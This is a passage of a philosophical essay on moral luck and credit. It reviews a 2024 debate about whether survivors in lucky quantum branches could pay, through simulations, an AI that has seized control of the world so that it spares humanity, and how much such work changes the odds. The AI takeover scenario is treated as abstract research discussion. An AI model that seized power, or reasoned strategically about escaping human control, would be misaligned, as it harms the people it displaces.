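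A driver who hits a child could easily have passed a moment earlier and hit nobody, but C, the claim the operator relied on, could not have been true. If an event is a matter of luck only when it could easily have gone differently, then she wasn't unlucky. This doesn't make her more at fault, since she had no better way of knowing the result than the driver did. Her bad luck was to rely on C rather than on one of the other claims for which she would have had equally good evidence.

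### Working towards a result that may already be fixed

In 2024 several writers disputed whether physics has already settled if humanity would survive an AI takeover, and whether people can take credit for the outcome. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, argues that an AI that took control of the world might have a reason to leave people alive. If humanity succeeds in building a superintelligent AI that shares its aims, he wants the survivors to simulate many civilisations like ours and give ten real planets to any simulated AI that seizes power but leaves its humans alone. An AI that had really seized power might then spare the Earth, since it couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation. In terms of quantum branches, people in the lucky ones would give up planets to save people in the unlucky ones.

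Nate Soares had already objected to a similar proposal, arguing that there might be too few lucky branches. He pointed out that a 20% credence that humanity will succeed doesn't mean that it succeeds in 20% of the branches. He guessed that the result is "grossly overdetermined", so small physical accidents would almost never change it. If success required 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, the surviving branches would have about 2⁻⁷⁵ of the total weight, or roughly 1 part in 4 × 10²². Even if the survivors offered everything they owned, an AI that weighted their offer by the weight of their branches would hardly give up one star for it.

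Soares later explained that 2⁻⁷⁵ stands for this threshold, at which the survivors have just enough to trade for a single star. He did not mean it as an estimate of how doomed anyone is, but he did guess that if people die, the branches in which versions of them survive have far less weight than 2⁻⁷⁵.

Matolcsi asked why, in that case, Soares worked on AI safety instead of earning money to buy bed nets against malaria. Soares replied that it made no difference how firmly physics had fixed the result. Someone in a deterministic universe who didn't know whether her world would survive wouldn't give up merely because the answer was determined. This seems right. C was false before the operator chose a plan, but her choice still mattered. Her work would have been pointless only if nothing she did could have changed the result.

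Matolcsi then made a stronger argument. Quantum events helped determine that Soares's parents had him rather than a different child. If quantum events over the last 50 years could change humanity's chances by at most 2⁻⁷⁵, Soares's life's work can't change them by more than that.

Ryan Greenblatt, another participant, put numbers on this. He supposed that Soares was 35 and that without him the probability of an AI takeover would be higher by 1 in 10 billion. One bit of quantum randomness 35 years ago could have determined whether somebody as useful as Soares existed. One bit can therefore change the risk by at least 1 in 10 billion, which is vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵. For a split only ten years ago, Greenblatt imagined that about ten bits might save Soares from an illness and so give him an extra week of work. As a fraction of a 20-year career, that week would lower the risk by about

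$$\frac{1}{52\times 20}\times\frac{1}{10^{10}}\approx\frac{1}{10^{13}},$$

or 1 in 10 trillion. Greenblatt admitted that even if 1 branch in 10 billion survived, the survivors would find it hard to pay for all the others.

Soares agreed that quantum events matter much more the earlier they happen, because over several decades they change who is born. His claim was about the last few years or less before a disaster, and about worlds where humanity comes nowhere near success. His best guess was that saving an already doomed world from now on would take more than 75 changes of a quantum bit, though he hadn't thought about this in detail.

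The two sides can both be right, because they average over different things. Suppose a researcher is almost certain that the result is the same in all but 2⁻⁷⁵ of the branches, but doesn't know whether it is survival or death. She also thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the problem is so finely balanced that her work would change the result in 1% of the branches. Her work then raises the probability of survival by about 10⁻⁶ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸, far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. But if humanity dies, she should still be almost certain that it survived in hardly any branches.

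Matolcsi's limit therefore applies separately to each way the facts might be, not to her average over all of them. Greenblatt noticed this difficulty in his own estimate, which averaged over logical facts that might make Soares's work very helpful or no help at all. Soares took a similar view when he said that his choices have a point because of the worlds in which they affect survival.

Another reader compared the work to voting. Even if one person's career can't change the result, many careers together might, and someone who rejects CDT could count that as a reason to work. She would reason like a voter who takes responsibility for the output of a procedure that many people share.

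### The child and the firefighter

Matolcsi also argued that people in a doomed branch could take some of the credit for their own rescue. If they would have paid to save others had they been lucky, their decision correlates with that of the luckier people who do pay, and in that sense, he said, their decision partly saves them.

Soares compared them to a child who watches a firefighter pull a woman out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were that big and strong. The child and the firefighter may reach the same conclusion by partly similar reasoning, but Soares thought the child deserved almost none of the credit. When another participant asked whether he meant that the child was slightly responsible, Soares said he meant the comparison more as a *reductio ad absurdum*. The other participant thought the child deserved no credit. In his view, credit belongs to the agent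 who makes a decision, or perhaps to the algorithm that the agent used, but never to other agents who run the same algorithm.

Matolcsi accepted the comparison for a much more competent civilisation whose history split from ours long ago. He rejected it for survivors who are genetic copies of people alive now, because their decisions would correlate fairly strongly with those people's own. There is a trade-off between how similar the survivors are and how many of them there are. As Soares pointed out, branches that split off earlier contain more survivors, but those survivors may care less about us in particular and have many more doomed populations to save. The people with the best claim to share the credit are therefore the least likely to have anyone to share it with. (Soares later conceded to Matolcsi that he had been wrong about a different obstacle, which was whether survivors could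 identify the right civilisations to pay for.)

Some decision theories require more than a high correlation before they give an agent credit for an outcome. The firefighter would still have gone into the building if the child had been a coward, so the rescue didn't depend on the child's way of deciding. A survivor who was the same person as her doomed counterpart until last year may well use the same decision procedure. Suppose the survivor will pay with probability 0.6 if that procedure favours paying and 0.1 if it doesn't. An FDT agent in the doomed branch can say the procedure's output raised the probability of rescue by 0.5. A CDT agent there will say her own decision didn't change it, because nothing she does affects another branch. If the two people decide in different ways and are both generous only because they had the same childhood, an EDT agent may still count the correlation,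 but an FDT agent will not.

Even under FDT, the survivor deserves more praise than the person she rescues. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that an agent deserves more praise when she sacrifices or risks more to act, as when she risks her life. The firefighter risks his life and the survivors give up planets, while the child and the people in the doomed branch give up nothing.

It also matters whether the doomed person would have paid. Matolcsi expected that if he survived, he would no longer be afraid, and might decide a million years later that ten planets were too much to spend on people in other branches, so he wanted to commit in advance. Wei Dai replied that he couldn't see why such a promise would bind a later self who no longer thought paying was a good idea. If Dai is right, a doomed person's credit depends on what she would have done once safe, whatever she promised while in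 danger.
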